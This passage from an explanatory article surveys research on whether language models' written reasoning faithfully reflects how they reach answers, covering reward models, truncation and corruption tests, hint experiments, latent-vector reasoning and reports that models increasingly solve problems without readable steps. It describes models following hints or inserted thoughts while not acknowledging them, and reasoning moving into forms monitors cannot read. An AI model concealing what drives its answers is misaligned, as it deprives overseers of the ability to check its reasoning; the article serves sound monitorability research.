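| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on worked solutions hardly changed how often the answer was right, but greatly reduced the number of faulty steps. The figures for faulty steps are rough. The first ranges from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both annotators had to agree on a mistake or one was enough.

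The outcome reward model did nearly as well as the process reward model, and its scores agreed better with the step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Correct steps are probably the most reliable sign that the final answer to a school mathematics problem will be correct, so a network that predicts the outcome learns to detect them. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other data.

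Step labels improved accuracy more on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues, and solved 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a more difficult set. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%. Both the problems and the number of labels differed between the two studies, so it isn't clear which explains the larger gain. The labels were used to train a verifier that picks among finished solutions, so they affected which reasoning the system kept rather than how the language model wrote it.

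Human step labels are expensive, and researchers soon found ways to do without them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several methods that create labels by Monte Carlo estimation, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. A model continues many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score estimates the same probability that an outcome reward model predicts, so a wrong step can get a high score if the model usually recovers from it.

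By early 2026, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly built reasoning models in two stages. They fine-tuned the model on long written reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded results a program can verify, such as a correct final number. The theorems on parity assume a target for every step, which only the first stage supplies. In the second stage, the model may write any reasoning that leads to a correct result.

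A model's written steps can be correct without being faithful, since it could write flawless algebra and still reach its answer another way. Training that directly targets the written steps can even make them less informative about how the model reached its answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short, or changing it

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

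The last two columns of the table show how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the team cut or altered the text. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and 1 means it always did.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Cut short | Mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
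| Mixed exams (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On algebra questions, the model's answer with its complete reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so an answer can depend on the reasoning without benefiting much from it.

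In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model used the altered figure even though the question still gave the correct one. This is better evidence that its answer depended on the written reasoning than a changed answer alone would be.

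An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have computed it before writing anything, which would make the reasoning only a justification, or it may be able to compute the answer either from the written reasoning or directly from the question.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the benefit came from the extra computation that additional tokens allow. The dots did not raise accuracy. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, which suggests the model was not hiding information in its choice of words. Both results come from a 2023 model that wrote a few sentences at a time, whereas current models often write thousands of words.

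A model's answer seems to depend more on its written reasoning when less information can bypass that reasoning. In factored decomposition, a model splits a question into sub-questions and answers each in a separate context, so it can't use the rest of the question to guess a sub-answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting the reasoning changed the final answer most often with this method and least often with ordinary chain of thought.

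### Influences that the text leaves out

Researchers can also leave the reasoning to the model and add a hint to the question that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, something outside the written reasoning determined the answer.

Current reasoning models write out their reasoning, then give an answer with a short explanation, and a hint can appear in one but not the other. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how often open-weight models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. The rate was 72.2% for hints that appealed to consistency, 62.7% for hints classed as unethical, and 38.7% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone. Models differed widely, and DeepSeek-V3.2 left out hints that invited agreement in 80 of 82 cases.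 Longer reasoning made no meaningful difference.

In these cases, the reasoning disclosed more than the answer did. The rates exclude hints that appeared in neither, so they give little information about how often the reasoning itself is incomplete.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, which inserts a thought into the reasoning. One insertion told the model to avoid naming Einstein because pseudoscientists had misused the name, and another gave hatred of humans as the reason. If the name is then missing from an answer where one would expect it, the model has followed the inserted text. As the title indicates, the insertions affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this. An answer can therefore depend on the written reasoning even when the model's own account denies it.

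### When the steps have to carry the computation

These results may matter less for difficult problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing, the writing must carry part of the computation, and a reader can follow at least that part. A model's limited number of layers is a reason to expect this, and the experiments of Lanham and colleagues fit it. The model's answers depended most on the written reasoning in algebra, where it did worst without reasoning, and least on science questions that it could answer anyway. Dependence was also lower for larger models on most tasks, since they need the text less, and for easier addition problems.

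The argument shows that the text carries some of the computation, but the text may still omit other influences on the answer. A model may need written algebra to work out what each option implies, and a hint may still determine which option it argues for.

Training might directly strengthen the link between the written reasoning and the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that needs no step labels and rewards reasoning for having high mutual information with the model's own output. In their tests, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. High mutual information alone can't guarantee that the answer depends on the reasoning, because it would be just as high if the model chose its answer first and then wrote an argument that revealed it.

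### Reasoning in hidden vectors

The argument from difficulty assumes that a model can carry its results forward only as text. Some newer designs remove this restriction. Coconut takes the last hidden state at one position and uses it, instead of a word, as the input at the next. This returns a result from the top layer to the bottom in a form that no one can read. Coconut trains these hidden states only through the loss on the final answer. A related method, CODI, also trains the model to match written reasoning as a whole, but neither method specifies which hidden state should represent which step.

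*SIM-CoT* (2025) adds that supervision. Given a question x, the model produces a fixed number K of vectors z₁ to z_K and then writes its answer y. During training, a separate decoder has to reconstruct the text of reasoning step s_k from the vector z_k. In outline, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x, z₁, …, z_K) − λ Σ_k log q(s_k | z_k)

where q is the decoder's probability for the text and λ weights the auxiliary loss. For the pen problem, z₁ would have to yield "3 × 4 = 12" and z₂ "12 − 2 = 10". After training, the developers remove the decoder, so the model needs only K extra positions, far fewer than the number of tokens in a written solution.

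The vectors feed into the later computation, but the decoder is a side head, so its text shows only that a step can be decoded from z_k. The answer could depend on other information in the vector.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) supervises hidden steps in two ways. Its main system, LOTUS, runs the same layers repeatedly to produce all K steps in parallel, each as a block of several vectors. It decodes these blocks with the same output head that produces the answer. A variant uses a separate decoder, like SIM-CoT's, which can model each step word by word, but the supervision then no longer passes directly through the answer's output head. Because this decoder is trained with teacher forcing, it may also be able to predict the next words of a step from the correct earlier ones, in which case the vectors would need to encode less of the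 step.

### What models can now solve without writing

The range of problems that require written steps is shrinking. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests in which models solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

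AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several properties that overseers rely on and that are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. The mathematics result shows that, on many more problems than before, difficulty alone is no longer a reason to assume that GPT-6 Astra works out its answer in the text. It doesn't show that the model ignores its written reasoning when it does produce some.

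OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models are better at reasoning without written steps if their pretraining reached a lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text more accurately. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Better text prediction is the basic aim of pretraining, so developers are unlikely to give it up to keep the reasoning readable.

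OpenAI also found that some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Two passes through 60 layers amount to 120 layers, enough for the 100-step problem without any written reasoning.
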